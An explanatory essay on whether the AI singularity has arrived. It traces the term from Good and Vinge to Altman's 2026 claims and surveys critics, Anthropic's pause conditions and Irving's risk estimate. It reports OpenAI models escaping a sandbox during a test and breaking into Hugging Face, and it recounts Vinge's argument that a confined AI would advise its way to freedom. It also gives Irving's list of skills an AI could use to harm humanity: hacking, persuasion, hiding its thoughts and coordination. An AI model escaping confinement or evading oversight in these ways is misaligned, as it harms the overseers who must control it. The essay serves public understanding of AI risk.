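# Has the AI Singularity Arrived? What Experts Say About Machine Intelligence and Human Control

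## What the singularity means

On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026).

The singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) is so capable, and advancing so fast, that people can no longer predict or control how it changes the world. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across the range of mental tasks. *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind* (Hurt, 2022) illustrates its opposite, narrow AI, with a program that can beat a master of the board game Go but cannot drive a car. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all fields. Recursive self-improvement is AI designing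 better AI, which in turn designs better AI, with little or no human work. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, accelerating rise in capability that this process might cause. Writers disagree about all of these definitions, and most of all about the definition of "singularity".

### Where the term came from

Mathematicians were the first to use the word "singularity". In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) explains it with the function y = 1/x. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows past any finite limit, and when x is zero, y has no value. Astrophysicists later borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where density apparently becomes infinite.

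The term "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. The change looked to them like "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a long obituary and doesn't mention intelligent machines. Kurzweil quotes it as von Neumann's own words, but the wording is Ulam's.

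In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that machines able to learn would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good described how machines might surpass people in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to match a baby, and a little more to match a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning faster than any science ever had. Good guessed this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machines might stop improving and be useful only for tasks like finding information and writing uninspired poetry, but he thought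 this less likely. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the better-known version of the argument.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to the idea. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine Omni as his first use of the word in print. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, spread the term. In it, Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to then speed up, because the new minds would drive it and would probably create still better minds. Existing models of the future would become useless. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, because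 when they extrapolated carefully, they reached a point they could not see past.

AI was only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. The others were computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Later summaries tend to leave out the other three. *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, credits Vinge with a precise definition in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, and the acceleration that follows is beyond human prediction or control. Vinge's own essay is less precise. At one point he calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and at another he says the essence is the runaway.

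Vinge described the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and argued that confining the machine would fail. He reasoned that if you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, over some years of your own time you could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set you free. He thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour machines without them.

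In his book, Kurzweil used the same word for a much happier prospect. His singularity is a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly, and people merge with their machines. "We will gain power over our fates," he wrote, but he warned that the change would also strengthen people's ability to act on destructive impulses. He expected technological growth to stay finite and to look vertical only to people who had not enhanced themselves.

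Kurzweil expected AI to reach the human level by about 2029. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he puts the singularity in 2045, when the non-biological intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts finds the 2045 date hard to justify, because no particular event seems tied to the billionfold mark and his forecasts for the early 2030s would already be profoundly disruptive. That objection seems right. On Kurzweil's account, 2045 is a point on a smooth curve, and somebody living through it could reasonably put the singularity a decade earlier.

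### Good's argument

Good's reasoning in 1965 was short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn. (Good leaves this step unspoken.)
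5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge includes that condition when he quotes Good, but Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers both end the quotation just before it. As a result, many readers have probably seen the argument without the condition.

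In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives the most careful reconstruction of the argument. He distinguishes AI of at least average human intelligence (AI), AI more intelligent than any human (AI+), and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse (AI++, or superintelligence). He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that if there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades, and that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow within further decades. Each premise holds only in the absence of "defeaters", meaning disasters, shortages, or a decision by people or machines not to continue. Chalmers thought such a decision was the most likely thing to stop the process.

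The last step, from AI+ to AI++, relies on Good's argument, which Chalmers presents as a mathematical induction. The first machine more intelligent than its maker exceeds it by some amount δ. If every machine in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the series will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

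The outcome depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10 per cent better than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times better than the starting point. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with gains that halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. In that case every machine still builds a better one, for ever, but the total improvement never passes about 21 per cent.

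Chalmers finds the proportionality thesis plausible. His example is Turing, whose modest lead over an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. One brilliant man is weak evidence for how a series of machines would behave, and Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

Another objection is that "intelligence" may not be a single, measurable thing. Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't need it to be. It needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can build still better programmers. Other abilities then rise to the extent that they correlate with that one, so an explosion in programming ability might improve scientific ability but not wisdom. Chalmers says it is an open question how closely such abilities correlate.

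Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described one in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and human-level AI systems take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This is a singularity in the mathematician's sense, but physics rules it out because no real computer can speed up without limit. Chalmers reserves "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity. He notes that many people use the word more loosely, for any technological change fast enough to have unpredictable consequences.

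### Five elements in one word

In these texts, "singularity" covers five ideas: intelligence above the human level, self-improvement, acceleration, unpredictability and loss of control. Loss of control here means that people cannot correct, stop or recover from what AI systems do. No two writers combine the five ideas in the same way.

| | Above human level | Self-improvement | Acceleration | Unpredictability | Loss of control |
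|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, as Ulam recalled | Absent | Absent | Central | Implied by the break in human affairs | Absent |
| Good | Central | Central | Yes, as an "explosion" | Hinted at | Open; depends on a docile machine |
| Vinge | Central | Expected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | Central | Partial | No; people gain power |
| Chalmers | Central | Central | Likely, but argued for separately | Not part of the definition | Open; depends on design |

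Kurzweil compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see. But he points out that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes by reasoning, and he thinks we can learn about what lies beyond the singularity in the same way. He wrote a long book of forecasts on that basis.

In practice, these elements can occur separately. Technology can accelerate with ordinary human minds in charge, which seems to be all von Neumann had in mind. Machines could surpass people and then improve each other by ever smaller steps. A spectator who cannot predict a strong chess program's next move can still switch it off. People could also lose control of something that is not especially intelligent, as they do with computer viruses. So evidence for one element is not automatically evidence for the rest, and a person who says "the singularity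 is here" may mean all five or only two.

### How the systems in dispute work

The current debate is mostly about large language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a computer feeds the network passages from an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. It does this over trillions of words. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, which nobody programs in by hand.

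Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and reward it for output that people or automatic checks score highly. This second stage turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions or writes working code.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so using it does not change it. Riemer and Peter point out that a model that breaks into a computer system is the same model afterwards. To produce a more capable model, a developer usually has to run more training, which takes tens of thousands of specialist chips at the largest scale. Whether AI is improving itself therefore depends on who, or what, does the work of producing the next model.

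On its own, a model only produces output such as text. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools to carry out a task over many steps. Ordinary software gives the model the task and a record of the steps so far. The model writes the next step, such as a command to search a file. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Riemer and Peter stress that the goal is in this loop, outside the model, and that the software has to supply it again on every cycle. The record also serves as memory, so an agent can act on something it found a hundred steps earlier even though the model's weights haven't changed.

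Training still shapes how a model approaches any task, including whether it cheats. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. Nobody can yet guarantee alignment, so developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems.

### One incident, two verdicts

OpenAI disclosed that, in the days before Altman's remark, two of its models escaped their closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

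Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity. In his view, an AI escaping its sandbox and people losing control of it would be part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

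Altman could accept all of that description. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reads him, he sees the transformation starting while people remain in control and daily life still feels normal, so a successful shutdown does not count against his claim. He and Jackson can agree that AI is highly capable and that people have not lost control of it, but they disagree about what "singularity" means. Altman, much as Kurzweil does, uses the word without including loss of control. Jackson requires loss of control and also machines with goals of their own, a condition that is not in Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

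## The case that the singularity has begun

Altman gave the fullest statement of this view a year before the podcast, in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on his personal blog. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." "Takeoff" is jargon for the moment when AI begins to improve itself (Fortune, 2025). People in the field disagree about whether it will be slow or fast, and Altman's title put him roughly on the slow side.

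His claim was fairly modest. Researchers were already using AI to do AI research, and he expected the resulting tools to help them build better ones. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", granting that it was different from a system updating its own code with no human involved. His evidence was scientists' own reports that they had become two or three times more productive, not a measurement of their output. He also saw other loops, such as money earned from AI paying for more data centres, which run more AI. And if people built the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, those robots might then run the mines, trucks and factories needed to make more.

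Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can turn back, yet somebody falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the crossing. Altman similarly suggests that we have passed a point of no return and that life beyond it is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". But in physics the singularity lies further in than the horizon, so the essay's first sentence, read strictly, puts the singularity in the future. Altman uses the term more loosely later in the essay, where he writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and describes people being amazed by something, then getting used to it, then expecting it as a minimum.

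He also made dated forecasts, which are the strongest point in the essay's favour. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the physical world. The forecast for 2026 has come true. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately used unreleased AI models to find weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

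### From "in the singularity" to "on the eve"

Altman made his July remark in a 70-minute episode about how to start a startup, Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026). It was a spoken aside, so it probably deserves less weight than a written essay. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him at greater length. Altman said that he and his colleagues were now in the moment they used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he had been waiting for it his whole life. He expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News took the claim to mean that AI can now improve itself and that the resulting progress may be hard to control, but neither idea appears in its quotations from him. He seems to have meant that he could now expect to see superintelligence, which had once been a distant dream. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that, for the first time in over a decade,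 Altman was thinking about what comes after it.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now has a rival AI company, agreed. "We are in the Singularity," he wrote on X in July, replying to a post about recent AI advances that included the Hugging Face break-in. He gave no argument. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for years, so he may have meant this as a warning, whereas Altman meant it as good news. Their agreement is weak evidence that the singularity has begun, because neither has said what he means by the word. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that the chief executives who make such claims shouldn't be taken seriously because none of them has defined the term.

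A month after the podcast, Altman sounded more cautious about how fast AI was changing ordinary life. According to a Chinese account of an interview from 23 August, 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he admitted that when GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He used himself as an example. He has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps to-do lists as he did twenty years ago.

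Then, on 6 December, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released an interview with Altman on its podcast, the a16z show. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the SF crowd" (San Francisco's technology circles) is right and that "we are on the eve of the singularity".

Read literally, this contradicts the July statement, since the eve of an event comes before it. But in the same interview Altman asked "How are we supposed to live through the singularity?" and wondered what daily life would be like now that AI makes discoveries so quickly. In one Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he says the strangest part of living through the singularity "so far" is how odd time has come to feel. A second translation, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), has "this upheaval" in place of "the singularity", so that line is weak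 evidence.

Altman probably uses the word "singularity" loosely. Sometimes he means a period of accelerating discovery, which he thinks we are living in, and sometimes the point at which AI surpasses human understanding, which he thinks is near. If so, his December wording narrows his July claim without withdrawing it. "In the singularity" could be taken to mean that the world had already crossed a threshold, but Altman now says the main event is still to come.

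Altman also described full recursive self-improvement as a button that people have yet to push, and said his confidence that nothing would go wrong for them if they did was "not super-high". In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) reject the July claim. Under the stricter definition they take from Vinge, Altman's December account would also place the singularity in the future.

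His view of the danger changed more than his view of the date. In the 2025 essay, he mentioned serious risks and said that developers must solve alignment before spreading superintelligence widely, but he also wrote that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything". By December he was arguing for a limit on how far AI may exceed people, so that people could still understand events and make good predictions. He called this a regretful conclusion for someone who is by nature an accelerationist, a person who wants technology to develop as fast as possible. He didn't think the limit had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter, perhaps through better explanations from machines or brain interfaces.

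### The argument for a gradual singularity

Altman has never laid out his argument in steps. Put together from the essay and the interviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. The singularity is a period of accelerating change, with no single moment of arrival.
2. The period begins when AI starts to speed up the development of AI.
3. AI has started to do that.
4. People adapt to each advance soon after it comes, so the early part of the period feels normal to those living in it.
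5. So the singularity has begun, and the fact that life feels normal is no evidence against it.

This argument has considerable merit. People usually don't notice when a large historical change begins. A weaver in the 1770s could not have known that the Industrial Revolution was under way, but would have been wrong to deny it because the village looked much as it always had. Altman prefers to compare the present with the Renaissance, which is even harder to date. In the December interview, he compared the two as periods when much new knowledge arrived at once and people combined old and new ideas in many fields.

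The fourth step also fits how people have reacted to AI. In the essay, Altman describes how quickly people go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. Somebody from 2020 would probably find the AI of 2026 astonishing, but people who watched it arrive mostly don't, more because they have grown used to it than because the technology is unimpressive.

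The best support for acceleration comes from 2026. Altman said in the December interview that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had predicted in January what models would be doing in mathematics by the end of the year. His interviewer said the mathematics professors he had talked to were equally surprised. Altman also said that a year earlier he would have ruled out a computer ever proving that no computation could break a given code. He is now agnostic about all such questions. Specialists could not predict their own field twelve months ahead, so at least one of the five elements of a singularity, unpredictability, is partly in place.

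Even so, step 1 weakens the claim that anything has *begun*. Altman describes progress as an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". That is true at every point on an exponential curve. If some measure of technology doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times today's level in ten years, and it was 1/1,024 of today's level ten years ago. Someone on the same curve in 1990 would have calculated the same ratios. No point on a smooth exponential is special, so none can mark the start of the singularity. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity will arrive in 2045.

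Altman can say the singularity has begun only if the curve has changed, and step 2 of his argument is meant to supply that change. If AI shortens the time that AI research takes, the doublings come faster, as they do in Yudkowsky's arithmetic, where each takes half as long as the last. Altman suggests this in his essay when he imagines doing a decade of research in a year, or in a month. So the strongest version of the view is that the singularity began when AI started to shorten the time between one advance in AI and the next.

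It is unclear how much AI must speed up research before the singularity can be said to have begun. Engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades, and those chips have made better design software possible. That is also a self-reinforcing loop, but few people would say the singularity began in the 1980s. Altman could reasonably reply that today's models do part of the thinking, whereas the older software did only the drudgery. The starting date would then depend on how large a share of the research AI does and how much faster the research goes as a result. The word "larval" suggests that both figures were small in 2025.

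### What could count against the claim

Quiroz-Gutierrez notices that, on Altman's account, people could treat each new thing AI learns to do as another sign that the transformation has arrived. This is a serious worry, because a dramatic breakthrough would count as confirmation, and so would an uneventful year, since Altman says the early singularity feels uneventful. Step 4 is a legitimate defence because it explains why one sort of evidence is missing. But it isn't positive evidence, since you would expect an ordinary day to feel the same whether or not the singularity had begun.

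Life may still feel normal because people have adapted to AI. Altman's August interview suggests another explanation, which is that most people and companies haven't yet changed how they work, just as Altman hasn't changed how he handles his email. Adaptation would fit a singularity that is well under way. Slow adoption would fit an ordinary technology, but it would also fit a very capable AI that the economy has been slow to absorb. You can tell the two explanations apart by looking at what firms do with AI and how their output changes, rather than at how people feel.

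Events could refute parts of Altman's view. The forecast about robots in 2027 could fail, and so could his prediction that the cost of intelligence will fall close to the cost of electricity as machines take over building data centres. Most importantly, progress could slow down. If AI systems did more and more of the research but AI advanced no faster, step 2 would no longer describe the beginning of the singularity.

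The claim that the singularity has begun is partly a forecast. If AI stalled in 2028 and stayed at the same level for thirty years, people in 2058 would say that the singularity never happened, not that it began in 2025 and then stopped. AI's current abilities are evidence of where it is heading, but they can't by themselves establish that the singularity has begun.

In December Altman came close to offering a measure of his own. He said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately, and people in 2020 could still roughly predict 2025, but now he can't say with any confidence what 2029 will bring. That would mean foresight has shrunk from twenty years to five and then to less than three, and one could call it a singularity when the figure is nearly zero. This is a helpful way to think about "the eve", but Altman's own essay is a reason to doubt the numbers. In it he asked readers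 to think back to 2020 and imagine how absurd "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded. If he is right about that, people in 2020 could not foresee 2025, at least in AI, and foresight may have been poor all along.

### The speakers' interests

Both men profit if people believe them. OpenAI sells access to its models and has been planning a share sale. It also needs enormous sums for chips, power and data centres, a buildout that Altman said in August was fast becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. Investors will pay more for a company at the start of a singularity than for one that sells useful office software. Musk has similar incentives. Altman also used the July podcast to attack competitors, calling some other companies' visions "quite terrifying" and promising to push against them.

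Commentators noticed this long before July. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the pro-growth newsletter fasterplease, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but still treated the essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected that the essay tries to reassure people when the default outcome is clearly "not fine". Ars Technica's April column *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher, comparing many of Altman's statements to sales pitches and taking the essay's thesis to be that AI is all upside. That is unfair to the essay, which warns that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, could do great harm.

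None of this shows that the claim is false. A drug company profits when people believe its drug works, but the drug may still work, and a trial can test whether it does. Altman has also said things that seem to go against his interest. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), published in September, he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. The shared limits he called for in December would slow OpenAI down if labs adopted them, but they would also slow its competitors, so his proposal doesn't prove that he is selfless.

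Altman's stake in AI should affect how much readers rely on his word alone. Mathematicians can check a published proof no matter who benefits from it, and anyone can check in 2027 whether the predicted robots have arrived. But outsiders cannot check his claim that working with OpenAI's latest internal models has shown him how often people's intuitions about AI are wrong, and his stake is a good reason to wait until they can before accepting it.

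## The case that it is close but has not arrived

In July, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher and critic of Altman, told Al Jazeera that AI already posed serious problems of control but that the singularity had not arrived. Altman came close to that position in December, when he spoke of "the eve of the singularity".

Ó hÉigeartaigh directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a Cambridge programme on the global risks and governance of advanced AI. He also leads projects on AI governance with researchers in China and elsewhere, according to his profile at the university's Centre for Science and Policy. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he has worked on the long-term effects of AI since 2011 and was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Unlike Altman and Musk, he has no AI company to promote,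 but he has spent fifteen years studying what could go badly wrong with technology, so he has a professional stake in people taking the danger seriously.

Vision's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early interview with him, opens with the question of whether machines will soon be smarter than people and discusses where the technology was heading. Eight years later, he was discussing whether it had reached that point.

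### "We aren't there yet"

Ó hÉigeartaigh says of the singularity, "We aren't there yet." He defines it as AI transforming civilisation in ways that people cannot control or predict, and he thinks recursive self-improvement is the likely route to it.

Under this definition, astonishing results don't amount to a singularity unless civilisation itself has changed and people have lost both foresight and control. The definition doesn't specify how intelligent the machines must be. It also treats self-improvement as a way of reaching the singularity, whereas Riemer and Peter include it in their definition.

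Ó hÉigeartaigh can therefore accept much of what Altman points to. He agrees that AI has made breakthroughs in mathematics and science, now drives a good deal of programming, and has created new cyber threats. But a mathematician amazed by a model's proof can still check it, publish it or ignore it, and a company that runs AI-written code has chosen to run it. The cyber threats come closest to meeting his definition, because nobody at OpenAI told its models to break into Hugging Face, but OpenAI was still able to shut the models down.

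The Week quotes a similar judgement from a commentator named Szczerba, who thinks Altman may be right that AI is "steadily reshaping work and research" but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

However, if AI is not yet building its own successors, that shows only that the world hasn't taken the most likely route to a singularity. People might instead lose control gradually, by handing more and more decisions to AI systems that no company could give up alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Although each step would be reversible, the combined result might not be. On Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition, that could still count as a singularity, even if no AI had ever designed another. The claim that the singularity has not arrived therefore depends less on the state of self-improvement than on whether people can still correct and stop the systems they have.

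### The foothills

Ó hÉigeartaigh prefers a phrase from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 19 May 2026, after more than two hours of announcements about new models, agents, a smarter search box and smart glasses, Hassabis closed the main presentation at Google's developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that Hassabis chose the line deliberately, quoting him as saying, "We debated it back and forth."

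Hassabis repeated the phrase at Stanford in June, in a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He said that ten years from now we will realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now". He thought AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. The Industrial Revolution took roughly a century in Britain, so he seems to mean a transformation that takes about a decade.

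The foothills metaphor suits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument better than either of Altman's, because a call for governments to act assumes that they still have something to decide. Walkers in the foothills are already climbing, but they can stop, turn round or take another path. Altman's event horizon allows no return, and the eve of an event leads to the event whatever anybody does. At Stanford, Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation" that could keep pace with them.

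Hassabis's "foothills" phrase is partly a forecast, as Altman's claim is, because it assumes there are mountains ahead. Hassabis partly acknowledged this in June, when he left the verdict to people in 2036. He also first used the phrase at a product launch, so it deserves less weight for the same reason Altman's July remark does.

### What is still missing

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had reached a similar verdict a few weeks before Ó hÉigeartaigh. Its post *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," they write. In their view, AI still lacks judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. They add that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but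 could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Clark had put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The post sketches three futures:

- **Progress stalls.** Returns to scale shrink, or chips and electricity run short, and society spends years absorbing the AI it already has. Favaro and Clark think this is unlikely.
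- **AI does most of the work, but people still set the direction and judge the results.** They think this is where the evidence points.
- **AI builds its own successors.** The availability of computing power then sets the pace, and people mostly oversee and check.

The second of these is a fair description of the foothills. To explain why it differs from the third, Favaro and Clark invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process you haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people do a share *h* of the work of AI research and machines do the rest instantly, research can go at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. The ceiling is ten times the old speed if people do a tenth of the work, and a hundred times if they do a hundredth. People stop setting a ceiling only when *h* reaches zero. Anthropic has already run into this effect, because Claude now writes code faster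 than the company's engineers can review it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also distinguishes research that AI merely assists from fully autonomous AI research, which it calls "intelligence recursion." It describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. In theory, 10,000 copies of it would equal a million researchers. The paper then considers an overall speed-up of only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

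So there is a principled reason to say that something important hasn't happened yet. But the arithmetic also counts against this view, because much of the acceleration could arrive while people are still formally in charge. The ceiling on acceleration doubles each time the human share of the work halves, with no jump until that share is zero. A laboratory where people did a hundredth of the work could truthfully say "We are not there yet" while moving up to a hundred times as fast as it used to, and people outside it might already have lost any practical chance to respond.

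### Acting first

Under Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition, people would have little control after a singularity, so he concludes that they have to use their control before one happens. He wants oversight, outside audits and public debate now, and he thinks a coordinated slowdown may be necessary.

This argument doesn't depend on when the singularity will arrive. It works if the singularity is three years away and still has some force if it is thirty. It does assume that early safeguards affect what happens later, an assumption that *Superintelligence Strategy* partly supports. Controlling a recursion, in which AI systems build their successors, means controlling its first step, and the safeguards on today's systems are only partly reliable. A hidden flaw in the first system may pass to the systems it builds. Favaro and Clark also worry that rare misalignment in present models could compound from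 one generation to the next until people lose control. But they allow that AI systems might instead find solutions to alignment that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they find none.

Altman's remarks about OpenAI's unreleased models, which outsiders have no way to check, show why the audits should come from *outside*.

A slowdown is much harder to arrange than an audit. Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI, so that alignment research and social institutions could catch up. This is a request for an option, not for a pause. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if everyone could verify it. Its post lists what that would take:

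1. Several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, agree to stop under the same conditions.
2. Each can confirm that the others really have stopped.
3. The agreement states what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

The second condition is the most difficult technically. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever quietly carries on could inherit the lead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also identifies the huge computing infrastructure behind these systems as a complication for monitoring and enforcement. A data centre that draws as much power as a town is hard to miss, but one training a new model can look much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof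 that verification is possible, but says such arrangements took decades and "We don't have that long."

AI researcher Jeremy Howard thinks Anthropic could act sooner. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he proposes that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while letting everyone else use it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he writes. He complains that Anthropic instead uses its best model for this research. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he thinks a company that does should behave differently.

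He is wrong to say "by definition", because rivals with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, and the frontier would keep moving under a new leader, though perhaps more slowly. Still, his complaint about Anthropic's conduct has some merit. The company concedes that one laboratory could pause on its own immediately, but says this would do little except change who is in front. That prediction is reasonable, but every leading laboratory can make it about itself, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts the same reasoning among governments, whose officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

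Others have therefore focused on governments directly. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (July 2026) calls for a deal between all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Its supporters want the move to superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. A slowdown that left out either country would probably fail, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's years of work with Chinese researchers look more relevant here than his views on definitions.

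### If the answers come too late

Geoffrey Irving goes further than Ó hÉigeartaigh or Anthropic and thinks the time to pause is now. Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation. In an October essay for Time, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He believes that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine whether that happens.

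Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to do it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists them as hacking, to spread between computers; persuasion, to get people to act for it; hiding its thoughts; and planning and coordination among many agents. Irving argues that these are very close to abilities that companies train for on purpose. For example, an agent that finds security holes for its owner has most of what it needs to exploit them.

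His main claim is that several of the most basic disputes about AI will probably remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. The reason, as he has explained elsewhere, is that present experiments use models that are still worse than people in important ways, so people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct it. Once models surpass their supervisors, they will increasingly supply the feedback that trains the next ones. Nobody has data from that stage, and the good behaviour seen in today's models may not carry over to it. Trial and error, the usual method, may also fail. A developer who produces a weak model notices and tries again, but a bad enough failure of alignment might not allow a second attempt.

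Irving says he isn't claiming precision for his 50 per cent, and uncertainty doesn't by itself produce even odds. Suppose three disputed questions matter, they are independent of each other, and each is a toss-up. The probability of disaster is one in eight if it requires the pessimists to be right on all three, but seven in eight if it requires them to be right on at least one. Two people equally unsure about each question could therefore reach very different estimates. But even one in eight would be an appalling risk, so the case for caution doesn't depend on the exact number.

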